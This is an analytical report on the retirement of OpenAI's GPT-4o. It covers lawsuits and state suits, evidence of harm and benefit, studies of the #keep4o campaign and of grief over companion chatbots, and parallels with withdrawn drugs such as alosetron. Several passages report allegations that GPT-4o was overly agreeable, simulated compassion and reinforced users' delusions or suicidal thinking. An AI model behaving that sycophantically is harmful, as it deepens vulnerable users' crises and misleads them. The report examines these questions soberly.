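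The plaintiffs' lawyers said that all eight cases concern GPT-4o in particular, and dated the harm to April 2025 or later, when they asked for one judge to handle the cases together. A judge granted the request on 3 February 2026, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The order covered 12 cases, and the judge declined for the time being to add a thirteenth. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* describes the whole group as arising from GPT-4o, though the organisation represents some of the plaintiffs.

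The order put the cases before one judge because they raise similar questions. It has no bearing on whether the allegations are true. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more people or families sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the group. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families were still in court on 1 December.

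OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) calls the cases complex and says that the first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. A defendant would be expected to say this, but it is a fair warning about complaints in general, because lawyers write them to win. In these eight complaints, the lawyers list "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms to every plaintiff, which is a legal allegation and should not be read as a diagnosis.

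The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of designing the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion. They want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied by pointing to its parental controls and other protections for young people.

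These state cases provide much less evidence about GPT-4o. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints about OpenAI's products in general, covering poor tax advice, children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes as well as suicide and delusions. The states also object to sycophancy in "some" of OpenAI's models. They filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages, so the eight complaints don't reflect eight independent investigations. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The eight complaints also follow Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), which may have encouraged states to try similar claims against an AI company. A state can generally win a case about misleading consumers without proving that the product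 caused a particular death, so a victory for the states would not settle whether GPT-4o harmed its users.

### Did GPT-4o cause the harm?

A transcript can prove that a model gave a suicidal person a terrible answer, but showing that the model caused the death requires evidence that the person would probably have lived if it had answered differently. This is difficult in any single case because people often have several reasons for despair, and someone who is already getting worse may talk to a chatbot more because of it. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT, and he believes those conversations taught the boy that a person of good character was bound to suffer. The count shows that the theme kept returning, but not who raised it or what the boy would have thought without the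 chatbot.

It seems more likely than not that GPT-4o made some people's situations worse. A chatbot that is available all night, remembers personal details and agrees with a frightening belief could plausibly strengthen that belief, even if the illness came first, just as alcohol can worsen a depression it did not start. Over a million people a week discuss suicidal plans on ChatGPT, and it would be surprising if the quality of its answers never affected what anyone did. We don't know how many people GPT-4o harmed, or whether it caused any particular death in the lawsuits.

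The comparisons suggest that GPT-4o was worse than the October GPT-5 at recognising danger, but they don't show that it was worse than competing products of its time. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the year before GPT-5, so most people who came to harm while using ChatGPT in that period would have been using it, however good or bad it was. Lawyers in the November cases had already sued another company, Character.AI, over similar harms, and the first GPT-5 did badly on OpenAI's own tests. Much of the danger therefore probably comes from how people use chatbots and how companies train them, with GPT-4o as an especially popular example.

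OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights more than once, but the plaintiffs' lawyers treat their cases as being about one version. The rollback returned users to the March version, which is the one the opensource4o coalition wants. If the plaintiffs are right that GPT-4o harmed users in the weeks after the rollback, the coalition is asking for the version that harmed them.

By February 2026, OpenAI was routing sensitive messages in ChatGPT from GPT-4o to newer models, a protection that the people in the first lawsuits didn't have. Tests of GPT-4o on its own overstate the danger of GPT-4o with routing, by an amount that depends on how often the router missed a worrying message. The evidence for withdrawing GPT-4o without routing is therefore stronger than the evidence for the removal that took place. That evidence applies most directly to the API and to any future release of the weights.

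### How good is the evidence of benefit?

Many users say that GPT-4o helped them with anxiety, depression, loneliness or daily tasks, and some campaigners describe it as assistive technology for disabled people. These reports deserve to be taken seriously because people can usually tell whether something makes their day easier, and because the campaigners describe uses that OpenAI's safety tests were not designed to measure.

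But the reports have the same weaknesses as the lawsuits. Someone who felt better after months with GPT-4o might have recovered anyway or done as well with a different chatbot. The people who sign petitions are also unrepresentative of users, since they don't include anyone who died, and users who came to regret using the model have little reason to sign.

Some of what disabled and neurodivergent users lose when GPT-4o is withdrawn can be tested. An autistic man might use it to work out whether an email from his manager is angry, and a woman with a brain injury might use it to break housework into steps. They could try a successor on the same emails and chores, and worse results would be good evidence of a specific loss. A general feeling of being understood is harder to test and closer to the kind of attachment that worried OpenAI, though it may still be valuable to the person who has it.

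Research on other chatbots gives some reason to expect benefits. Keeman and Keeman cite a trial in which the chatbot Woebot significantly reduced symptoms of depression in young adults, and a study in which people rated replies from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, as about 31% more empathetic than replies written by humans. The researchers attributed GPT-4's advantage to flattery, emojis and generic reassurance, so it is weak evidence that the replies did anyone lasting good. The best measured result in GPT-4o's favour is its caution about advice in Keeman and Keeman's own test, but that is not what most campaigners say they miss.

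OpenAI could probably answer some of these questions with data it already has. It tests updates on small groups of users before releasing them, and in August 2025 some accounts moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before others. If the order was close to random, the company could compare the two groups over the same days and see whether those still on GPT-4o had more conversations with signs of delusion or suicidal intent. It could also ask both groups how they were coping. A few days would be too short to detect slow changes such as growing dependence, but the results would be better evidence than petitions or complaints.

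## What do the campaigns show about users' needs, and what do they hide?

Thousands of GPT-4o's defenders explained in public why they wanted it back, and three researchers have classified what they wrote. Emotional attachment to the model was common in all three studies. But many posts were about choice, fairness or the quality of the replacements, and some of those complaints had little to do with whether GPT-4o was safe. We can't tell from the posts how many users needed the model, because they come only from people who cared enough to write.

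### What the campaigners wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around GPT-4o's first removal and its reinstatement. Two coders read every post and marked it for ten signs of dependence, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to work faster. Lai reports that about 13% of posts showed practical dependence, 27% showed emotional attachment, and 6% showed both. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

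The 13% figure probably overstates practical need. Most of it seems to come from the 143 posts coded as "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued, confident and understood. The coders marked only 55 posts, under 4% of the total, for productivity. Another 59% of posts got no code. All ten codes concerned dependence, so they would not cover a post that simply demanded the model back or objected to having no choice.

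Lai also used word lists to test whether posts that complained about lost choice were more likely to talk about rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The difference in the language of grief and friendship was small enough to be due to chance. Lai concludes that taking away choice helped turn private losses into a collective protest. That is plausible, but the strongest link comes from just 31 posts with words such as "forced", and saying that a change was forced is already close to saying that it was made without consent.

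Wu's much larger collection came from 6,270 accounts writing in 38 languages. The posts were coded by GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could be coded with up to two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
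| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25% |
| Personalised help with work, study or daily life, and shared history | 11% |

Nearly half of the classified posts made a specific demand. Of these, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, 21% objected to routing and similar interference, and 20% wanted more control over which model they used. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, including release of the weights, and about 1% wanted compensation or other redress. Since more than half of the posts with a demand did not ask for access, OpenAI could have met many of the requests, such as those for a frank explanation, without bringing the model back.

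These percentages are rough. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, not of demands, by comparing one person's labels for 200 posts with the majority label from five language models. Agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the main categories, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours after the August removal, more than 90% of them from X. About 78% of the Japanese posts expressed emotional attachment, against 38% of the English ones, so the odds of a post expressing attachment were almost six times higher in Japanese (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.1). Naito attributes the gap to culture, suggesting that Japanese users described a lost relationship while English speakers turned to protest, irony and jokes.

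A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it may partly reflect how Naito chose and coded the posts. He coded them with help from a version of GPT-5, settled disagreements with it himself, and put ambiguous posts in the category with the stronger emotional tone. He also put 32% of the English posts in "other", often because they were memes or in-jokes, against 14% of the Japanese ones. Without the "other" posts, the gap narrows to 91% against 56%. The paper reports agreement of 0.82 after correcting for chance, but he and the model disagreed on 18% of posts, so 0.82 looks like the raw rate and the corrected figure would be about 0.7. Even if the gap is real, people who post about ChatGPT in Japanese may differ from those who post in English in age, gender or what they use it for.

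All three studies count posts instead of people. In Lai's sample, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts and one account wrote 79 posts, while more than half of the 381 accounts posted only once. Wu's accounts averaged almost ten posts each. Trust or emotional support appeared in 37% of the posts that gave a reason, but that doesn't mean 37% of campaigners felt that way. The studies exaggerate attachment if the most attached users also posted the most, and concern for rights if organisers repeated slogans about rights every day.

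### People who don't post

Even on a low estimate, more than 100,000 people were still using GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced its retirement. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be a small fraction of that number, and some may belong to people who had already left or never used the model much. The other users might have been content with GPT-5.2, or upset but unwilling to say so under a hashtag.

Online communities present the same difficulty. A news report quoted on the link blog skybrian says the Reddit group r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has 48,000 users and describes most of them as strident defenders of GPT-4o. A count in January 2026 found only 6,255 posts in the group's whole history. Many more members may have commented, but a reporter who reads the group learns mainly what its active members think.

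People the model harmed are probably the hardest to find. The Human Line Project, which supports victims, has gathered about 300 accounts of delusions linked to chatbots, and most involve GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, said that many people were "still in their delusion". Someone in that position would not describe the model as harmful and might campaign to keep it. The group's own accounts overrepresent harm, since people contact it because something has gone wrong.

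Petition signatures are even weaker evidence of need. Signing takes a few seconds, and a person who finds the new model slightly dull counts as much as one who relied on the old one to get through the day. To measure need, a developer would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who had switched, what they used GPT-4o for and whether anything else worked.

The Princeton psychologist Rose Guingrich points out in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* that surveys users choose to answer don't solve this. She was instead asking people who had never used a companion app to try one for three weeks, and comparing them with people who used word-puzzle apps. The early results were neutral to positive. But three weeks is too short to learn much about people who have talked to the same model for a year.

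### Did only 0.1% of users want GPT-4o?

OpenAI's 0.1% figure seems a better measure because it includes users who never post. But the company did not say what total this was a share of, and journalists' estimates of the number of people differ widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assumed 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. AI Chief used 800 million weekly users and got 800,000.

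The lower figure is slightly too low if the weekly total is right. With 800 million users a week, ChatGPT must average at least 114 million users a day, even if each person uses it on only one day. Many people use it more often, so the true number was probably in the hundreds of thousands.

Campaigners had a good objection to the 0.1% figure. Free users had to move to the newer models, as a PC Mag report carried by APH Networks noted, so counting them makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was among people who could select it. If one user in twenty had a subscription, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

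Even most subscribers use whatever model the company gives them by default. Willison quoted figures from Altman showing that before GPT-5, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, although they were paying for access to several. Once GPT-5 began choosing for them, the share rose to 24%. If few people select a model, that is therefore weak evidence that they don't value it.

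This also counts against the campaigners. Much of GPT-4o's earlier audience used it because it was the default, and most subscribers in that audience did not care enough to switch back. Those who kept selecting it manually probably strongly preferred it.

How routing affected the figure is less clear. OpenAI counted how many people chose GPT-4o, so the figure may include people who had some of their messages answered by another model. But some users probably stopped choosing GPT-4o because their messages were often routed to another model, which would have lowered the count.

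The 0.1% figure supports OpenAI's claim that the retirement would directly affect a small share of its users, and is relevant to whether the model was worth the cost of running. But it doesn't measure how much those users would lose. If only one customer in a thousand uses a particular hearing-aid setting, for example, that customer may still find it indispensable.

### How much does losing a chatbot hurt?

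The best evidence comes from Replika, an app in which people create an AI companion. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered its developer to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The developer then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March the developer restored the feature, but only for people who had signed up before 1 February.

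*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika groups on Reddit in January and February 2023, using software to classify the mood of each post. The average number of negative posts a day rose from 23 before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points, compared with a fall of one point over the same weeks of 2022. The number of posts requesting or mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

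Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%). The increase is too large to be chance, and the timing suggests that the update caused much of it. But the number is still small, and a Reddit group, like a hashtag, attracts the most committed and most upset users. The researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects, and only 34 explicitly described a struggle, though 32 of those blamed changes in Replika.

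The same researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Each imagined an update to their companion. Some read that the companion had turned cold and rejected them, and others read that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original version. Everyone rated how much they would mourn their original companion on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | Average mourning, no way back | Average mourning, option to go back |
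|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Nothing changes | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to go back reduced how much people expected to mourn the cold companion by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44), which researchers usually consider a small to medium effect. People with that option still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion had not changed. When the companion had not changed, offering a way back made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. The experiment gives better evidence of cause than the Reddit posts do because it assigned participants to scenarios at random. But the participants were predicting their feelings about an imaginary event, and people often predict their feelings badly.

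Soulmate, another companion app, closed in September 2023 with about a week's notice (Al-Sibai, *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*). Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically. A few people were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University iSchool. Banks recruited volunteers through an online forum and had no comparison group, so her study doesn't estimate the size of the effect or how many Soulmate users grieved.

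Soulmate's users grieved over a business closure, and Replika's users grieved over a change intended to protect children. Even a developer with an excellent safety reason should therefore expect to cause some distress, and should count it as one of the harms of the withdrawal.

Uncertainty about whether a loss is final may make it harder to bear. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied about 800 Reddit posts on losing or leaving an AI companion, drawn from a collection of 307,717. People who thought the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who thought it was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion. One person, who kept feeding old conversations into a new chat without success, wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

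This interpretive study can't show how common such cycles are or whether hope causes them. Its findings are compatible with the Replika experiment, in which the option to go back helped, because a working option is different from an uncertain hope. GPT-4o's users had plenty of uncertain hope, since OpenAI had already reversed itself once and its chief executive kept making encouraging but vague remarks.

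### Home-made replacements

Some users tried to keep GPT-4o without OpenAI's agreement. Three days before the February removal, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that people were setting up their own versions at home, using the API and training them with the original model. A program that calls the API works only until OpenAI ends API access to GPT-4o. A separate model trained to imitate GPT-4o could last longer, but it might copy only the tone.

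Others moved their companion's character to a different model. They exported chat logs, wrote descriptions of the companion's personality and loaded both into another service. Most of the Soulmate users in Banks's study coped this way. One person in the Reddit study said a companion who had started on GPT was now "running in Kindroid", a rival app, and another described a partial "reincarnation" on Google's Gemini.

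Many GPT-4o users did not believe a transfer was possible. One person in Lai's sample wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Only 2% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives or ways to move. People in China had similar doubts this year after new rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence". ByteDance gave users of its chatbot Doubao three months to move their AI characters to a sister app, but the two apps' servers aren't connected, and users suspected the characters would not be the ones they knew (Sixth Tone).

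These replacements weaken the safety case for a partial withdrawal. ChatGPT's safety routing does not protect someone who talks to GPT-4o through a private program, and people who go to that trouble are probably among the most attached. No one has counted them, and the technical effort must have put off most users. Still, a developer that removes a model from its app for safety reasons but leaves it in the API may send some of the people it worries about to a less protected version.

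### Is the campaign a symptom of the hazard?

Some critics think the protests themselves prove that GPT-4o was dangerous. The headline of AI Chief's article on the retirement said that the backlash "proves AI companions are more dangerous than we think". They reason that if the hazard is emotional reliance, we should expect people who have been harmed to grieve, get angry and refuse a substitute. On this view, the campaign should sway a developer no more than a patient's demand for more of an addictive drug should sway a doctor.

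Naito makes the point more carefully. He argues that once many users are attached to a model, any later change feels like losing a companion, so the developer has only a limited time to fix safety problems easily. This can happen even if none of the users are ill. The most engaging models may therefore be the hardest to correct, whatever their merits.

The symptom argument has some merit. A model that nobody missed probably created little emotional reliance, and the posts show that many of GPT-4o's defenders were strongly attached to it. But a campaign is evidence of harm only if harmful models are more likely to provoke one than good models are. People also campaign for things that help them, and Claude Opus 3 had devoted users even though Anthropic raised no safety objection to it. The protests are some evidence that GPT-4o fostered dependence, but much weaker evidence than tests of how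 the model answered people in danger.

Campaigners reply that their reasons were often practical or matters of principle. There is good evidence for the claim about principle. Among the posts Wu studied that gave a reason, 29% mentioned rights and fair treatment, and about a third of those mentioned no other reason. Objecting to the loss of a product at short notice is not a symptom of a psychological problem.

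The claim about practical need is harder to support from the posts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reported that some users called GPT-4o a "vital accessibility aid". But of the posts Wu studied that gave a reason, only 11% cited personalised help or shared history, and 63% of those also cited trust or the relationship. People's public reasons may also differ from their real ones. Someone who is embarrassed to say "I miss him" may prefer to write about consumer rights, particularly when strangers are calling people like them delusional. About 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to that kind of treatment.

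Attachment also doesn't prove that someone is unable to judge their own interests. Banks told Scientific American that the Soulmate users she spoke to knew the chatbot was not a person, and roughly believed that their feelings were real even if the companion wasn't. People grieve for dogs and become fond of cars, and we don't conclude that they can't make decisions. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion less than they would a pet, though more than a favourite game character or brand.

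This reply succeeds for most adults, so a developer should listen to what attached users tell it. It does not cover children or people in the middle of a delusion, who are unlikely to appear in a study like Banks's describing their beliefs so clearly. Understanding also does not guarantee control. The person who wrote about a "cyclical sequence of pain" knew that the companion wasn't real but could not stop. And a competent adult can be harmed by something they fully understand, as many smokers are.

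The most serious problem with the symptom argument is that it could discredit any complaint. If users who protest are dependent and users who stay quiet don't need the model, nothing users do could count against withdrawing it. A company could use the same reasoning to dismiss people who were angry about a price rise. A developer therefore can't justify ignoring campaigners just because they are campaigning. Some of them may still be dependent, which a developer could investigate by asking about signs such as failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or friends they no longer see. A user could have or lack these signs whether they posted about GPT-4o every day or never.

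## Which withdrawn drugs came back, and on what terms?

Patients campaigned for withdrawn medicines long before anyone campaigned for a chatbot, and some of them got their medicine back. Three American cases help to separate the effects of the campaigns from those of new evidence or tighter controls.

| Drug (brand name) | Illness | Main danger | Sales stopped | FDA approved return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
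| Alosetron (Lotronex) | Irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhoea | Bowel damage and severe constipation | November 2000 | June 2002 |
| Natalizumab (Tysabri) | Multiple sclerosis | A rare brain infection | February 2005 | June 2006 |
| Tegaserod (Zelnorm) | Irritable bowel syndrome with constipation | Heart attack and stroke | March 2007 | 2019 |

### Alosetron's benefits and harms

Irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) causes abdominal pain with diarrhoea, constipation or both. It is not fatal, and most cases are fairly mild, but some people with severe IBS can hardly leave the house. The FDA approved alosetron on 9 February 2000 for women whose main symptom was diarrhoea. The drug blocks some of the serotonin signals between the gut and the brain, which slows the bowel and dulls pain.

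On average, alosetron did not help much. Wolfe (2004), in *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, described a reanalysis of one trial in which patients rated their pain from 0 to 4, and those on alosetron did barely better than those on a placebo. Across 27 trials of various IBS treatments, the median improvement rate in the placebo groups was 47%. Wolfe worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had petitioned the FDA to ban the drug, but sources friendlier to alosetron don't claim that it transformed the average patient's life either. A few people could still have benefited greatly. *Randomised clinical trial*, a later study of women with severe IBS, found improvements in quality of life and daily activities.

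The worst side effect was ischaemic colitis, damage to part of the bowel from too little blood flow. In the main trials before approval, three of 832 patients on alosetron developed it and none of the 700 on placebo did. Wolfe reported that in a larger trial it affected 10 of 1,819 women on alosetron within 24 weeks, or about one in 180, and none of the 899 on traditional treatment. Alosetron also caused constipation, sometimes severe enough to block or rupture the bowel.

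By 8 March 2002 the FDA had received 84 reports of ischaemic colitis and 113 of serious complications of constipation, according to its press release announcing the drug's return (FDA, 2002). These patients had 45 operations in total, and four died. Other sources give five or seven deaths, probably because they attribute doubtful cases differently.

About 275,000 people had taken alosetron by the time sales stopped, so the 85 colitis cases in Wolfe's count come to 0.31 per 1,000 patients. The rate in the larger trial was almost 18 times as high. Some patients outside the trial will have taken it only briefly, but doctors also fail to report many side effects, so the true number of injuries was probably well above the official count.

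### The company refused restrictions in 2000

On 28 November 2000 the FDA met the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, to discuss the injuries. Glaxo withdrew alosetron later that day. Many patients assumed that the FDA had withdrawn it, and they wrote to complain.

The FDA had offered to let the drug stay on sale under restrictions. Woodcock (2000), who ran the FDA's drug centre, told patients in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that Glaxo had turned down a programme that would have kept the drug available to severely affected people under close monitoring. Glaxo said the proposed restrictions were so tight that it had no choice but to withdraw the drug, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Glaxo Lotronex*.

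The two accounts are compatible, because a drug for a few thousand very sick women is a much smaller business than a drug for anyone with IBS and diarrhoea. Davis and Abraham studied the case in *Rethinking innovation accounting in pharmaceutical regulation* (2011), using internal FDA documents and interviews with staff. According to *The "Emergent Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory Capture* (2011), a blog post by the bioethicist Howard Brody, they concluded that the FDA's offer in 2000 was quite close to the terms on which the drug eventually returned, and that Glaxo had refused it for commercial reasons. If so, the patients spent two years without a drug they could have kept.

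### The campaign and the hearing

The Lotronex Action Group and the International Foundation for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders (IFFGD), a patient organisation that received money from the manufacturer, organised most of the e-mails to the FDA. In early 2001, FDA staff began talking to the newly merged GlaxoSmithKline about bringing Lotronex back.

In January 2002 the FDA wrote an open letter to patients, *Lotronex Information* (2002), that divided them into people with severe disease who had already done well on alosetron and people who had never taken it. The FDA thought the risks were substantially greater than the benefits for many in the second group. It admitted that it knew little about who was likely to be injured or how a patient could spot trouble early.

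There was a good medical reason to treat former users differently. IFFGD's *Treatment related risk, benefit, and access in functional GI and motility disorders* (2012) reports that between 65% and 74% of the colitis cases occurred within the first month of treatment, so a woman who had taken alosetron for six months without trouble was already past the most dangerous period. Public Citizen argued in *Allowing Lotronex Back on the Market Will Endanger Patients* that the FDA should allow the drug only as an experimental treatment for women who had used it before without harm, with a patient registry and prescribing limited to gastroenterologists.

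An FDA advisory committee heard the case on 23 April 2002. One patient, Diana Hoyt, said she had taken four anti-diarrhoea pills and put on a diaper so that she could speak for a few minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panel, Amid Patients’ Pleas, Urges Clearing Lotronex for Sale*. Two lawyers spoke against the drug on behalf of people it had injured. But nobody who had nearly died of ischaemic colitis testified, and accounts from women whose lives had improved dominated the hearing.

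Testimony like Hoyt's is strong evidence of how bad severe IBS can be, but weaker evidence that alosetron works, because she might have improved on a placebo. The committee recommended bringing the drug back under restrictions, and the FDA agreed on 7 June.

### Did the FDA give in to pressure?

The argument had begun a year earlier in *The Lancet*, when its editor, Richard Horton, accused the FDA's drug centre of becoming a servant of industry (*Lotronex and the FDA*, 2001). He said that senior officials had intimidated the agency's own scientists and excluded them from discussions, and that Woodcock had privately negotiated the drug's return with company executives. GlaxoSmithKline denied that there was a back channel and said the meetings were ordinary working sessions between scientific teams.

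Horton expected the public hearing to be a formality, and some evidence supports this. In 2001, California Healthline's *FDA Officials Consider Reintroducing Lotronex* reported that Woodcock's staff would probably ask the committee to recommend the best conditions for the drug's return, which assumes that it should return.

His most important evidence was an internal memo dated 16 November 2000, in which FDA scientists said that early warning of the side effects was "clearly not feasible". The planned advice was to stop taking the drug if abdominal discomfort got worse, but pain that comes and goes is a main symptom of IBS. The scientists also thought no risk-management plan could eliminate deaths and bowel removals.

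In a September 2002 *BMJ* article, the journalist Ray Moynihan asked whether the drug's return was a victory for patients' rights or regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the agency that is supposed to control it. Davis and Abraham lean towards capture, though they also blame pressure on the FDA's managers to show that they approved new treatments quickly.

Lotronex was the first drug that the FDA let back on the market after a safety withdrawal. The agency had offered restricted sales before the patients' campaign began, so it didn't abandon a ban because of their e-mails. But FDA official Victor Raczkowski told reporters that there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it" and that strong demand from patients had been the basis for the decision, according to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002).

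Patients and the company both wanted the drug back, so it is hard to say which of them persuaded the FDA. The evidence was poor, and three months before the hearing the agency still could not say which patients were at risk. It approved the drug's return mainly because it thought very sick women had more to gain, and much less because it had learned how to prevent the injuries.

### The conditions of return

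Alosetron went back on sale on 20 November 2002, for women with severe IBS and diarrhoea whom conventional treatment had failed. Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme, confirm that they could diagnose and manage IBS and the drug's complications, and agree to report serious injuries. Doctor and patient signed an agreement about the risks. Patients started on 1 milligram a day, half the original dose.

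Critics also objected to the lower dose. Public Citizen told the 2002 hearing that an FDA medical officer had found no adequate evidence that 1 milligram a day worked better than a placebo, although four times as many patients on that dose had dropped out of trials because of constipation. Reducing a dose does little for patients if it removes most of the benefit and leaves some of the harm.

The final terms were looser than the committee had wanted. The Los Angeles Times reported that the committee's plan would have required every patient to register in a national database. The company instead ran a survey, and by early 2004 only 42% of patients had signed up for it.

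Some doctors also did not comply. About 20% of those who prescribed alosetron in a given month had not enrolled, according to *GSK Lotronex* (2004), a report on an FDA review by the trade newsletter The Pink Sheet. When the company wrote to them, about three-quarters either enrolled or stopped prescribing, but other unenrolled doctors took their place. Pharmacies were evidently filling unenrolled doctors' prescriptions.

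Wolfe also complained that a fifth of patients lacked at least one of three signs of severe disease: frequent or severe pain, bowel urgency or incontinence, and restricted daily life. IFFGD's description of the programme requires only one of the three, which weakens the complaint.

### What happened to patients after the return

By early 2004, the FDA knew of eight new cases of ischaemic colitis and no deaths. Wolfe calculated a rate of 0.85 per 1,000 patients, nearly three times the rate reported in 2000, and called for the drug to be withdrawn again.

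Wolfe's comparison is shaky because patients in the survey were now being asked about their health, and 11 of the 16 complications he counted came to light that way. Better reporting could explain the whole increase. But the FDA should have been worried that, as Wolfe noticed, patients had reported half of the colitis cases themselves, even though enrolled doctors had promised to report serious injuries.

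Chang, Tong and Ameen (2010) later provided better figures in *Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron*, which reviewed reports on 29,072 patients who took the drug between November 2002 and June 2008. They found 0.95 cases of ischaemic colitis and 0.36 cases of serious constipation per 1,000 patient-years (equivalent to 1,000 people taking the drug for a year). Both rates were similar to those before the withdrawal, but none of these patients needed surgery or a transfusion, and none died.

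The programme apparently did not prevent the injuries but may have made them less serious. Doctors and patients who know the warning signs can stop the drug sooner, and every case that Chang and colleagues reviewed improved once the patient stopped promptly. The 2000 memo by FDA scientists seems to have been right that nobody could prevent the colitis, but too pessimistic about its outcome.

The absence of deaths is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If each prescription lasted a month, the published rates imply about 16 cases of colitis and six of serious constipation. Even if these cases had been as likely to be fatal as those reported up to 2002, there would have been about a 60% chance of seeing no deaths. The absence of surgery is stronger evidence, because surgery had been common enough among the earlier cases that the chance of seeing none in 22 would be only about 1%.

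Even that comparison may make the programme look better than it was. In 2000 doctors were probably more likely to report a patient who needed an operation than one who recovered at home, which would make the early cases seem more severe overall than they were. Wolfe's testimony also mentions a patient who had exploratory surgery for a blocked bowel after the drug's return. Chang and colleagues counted only cases that met agreed definitions, so they may have left that one out.

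In *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety*, Tong, Nicandro and colleagues (2013) followed the reports to the end of 2011. Colitis stayed at about one case per 1,000 patient-years, while the rate of constipation complications gradually fell. They thought the programme probably caused the decline in serious outcomes, but they had no comparison group of patients outside it.

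### Most former users never went back

Alosetron had 316,882 patients before its withdrawal and 29,072 in the first five and a half years after its return. The average fell from more than 30,000 patients per month on sale to about 430.

Much of this was intended. The FDA estimated that fewer than 5% of IBS cases are severe, and only some of those mainly involve diarrhoea. Total injuries fell steeply because far fewer people took the drug, and this was probably the arrangement's biggest safety gain.

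But some patients who qualified for alosetron also went without it. In a 2007 survey that IFFGD sponsored, only 19% of the 369 respondents whose symptoms met the prescribing rules had ever used the drug. IFFGD blames doctors' reluctance to join the programme and patients' fear of a drug with such a history. The company then selling alosetron paid for this part of the analysis and had an interest in finding unmet demand. GlaxoSmithKline had made a similar argument in 2004 when it asked the FDA to help remove barriers to prescribing, a request Wolfe called "ghoulish".

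The same survey is a useful check on the campaign because it included people who had never written to the FDA. Its 1,966 respondents were asked to imagine that the agency had removed a drug with a possible but unproven risk. About 48% wanted it kept off the market until the question was settled, and only 19% wanted it back, so the campaigners were not speaking for most patients. But among the 260 people who had been taking alosetron or tegaserod when sales stopped, 45% said that losing the drug had considerably or completely disrupted control of their illness.

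Among respondents with severe IBS, 15% said they would accept a 1 in 100 chance of death in exchange for total relief. Alosetron was far less dangerous than that, but it did not offer total relief.

### The FDA gradually removed the restrictions

In 2010 the FDA turned the programme into a REMS. Doctors had to complete training and enrol, patients signed a form, and pharmacists could fill a prescription only if it carried a special sticker. In 2013 an advisory panel voted to drop the sticker check. The FDA did so in 2016 and also made the training voluntary.

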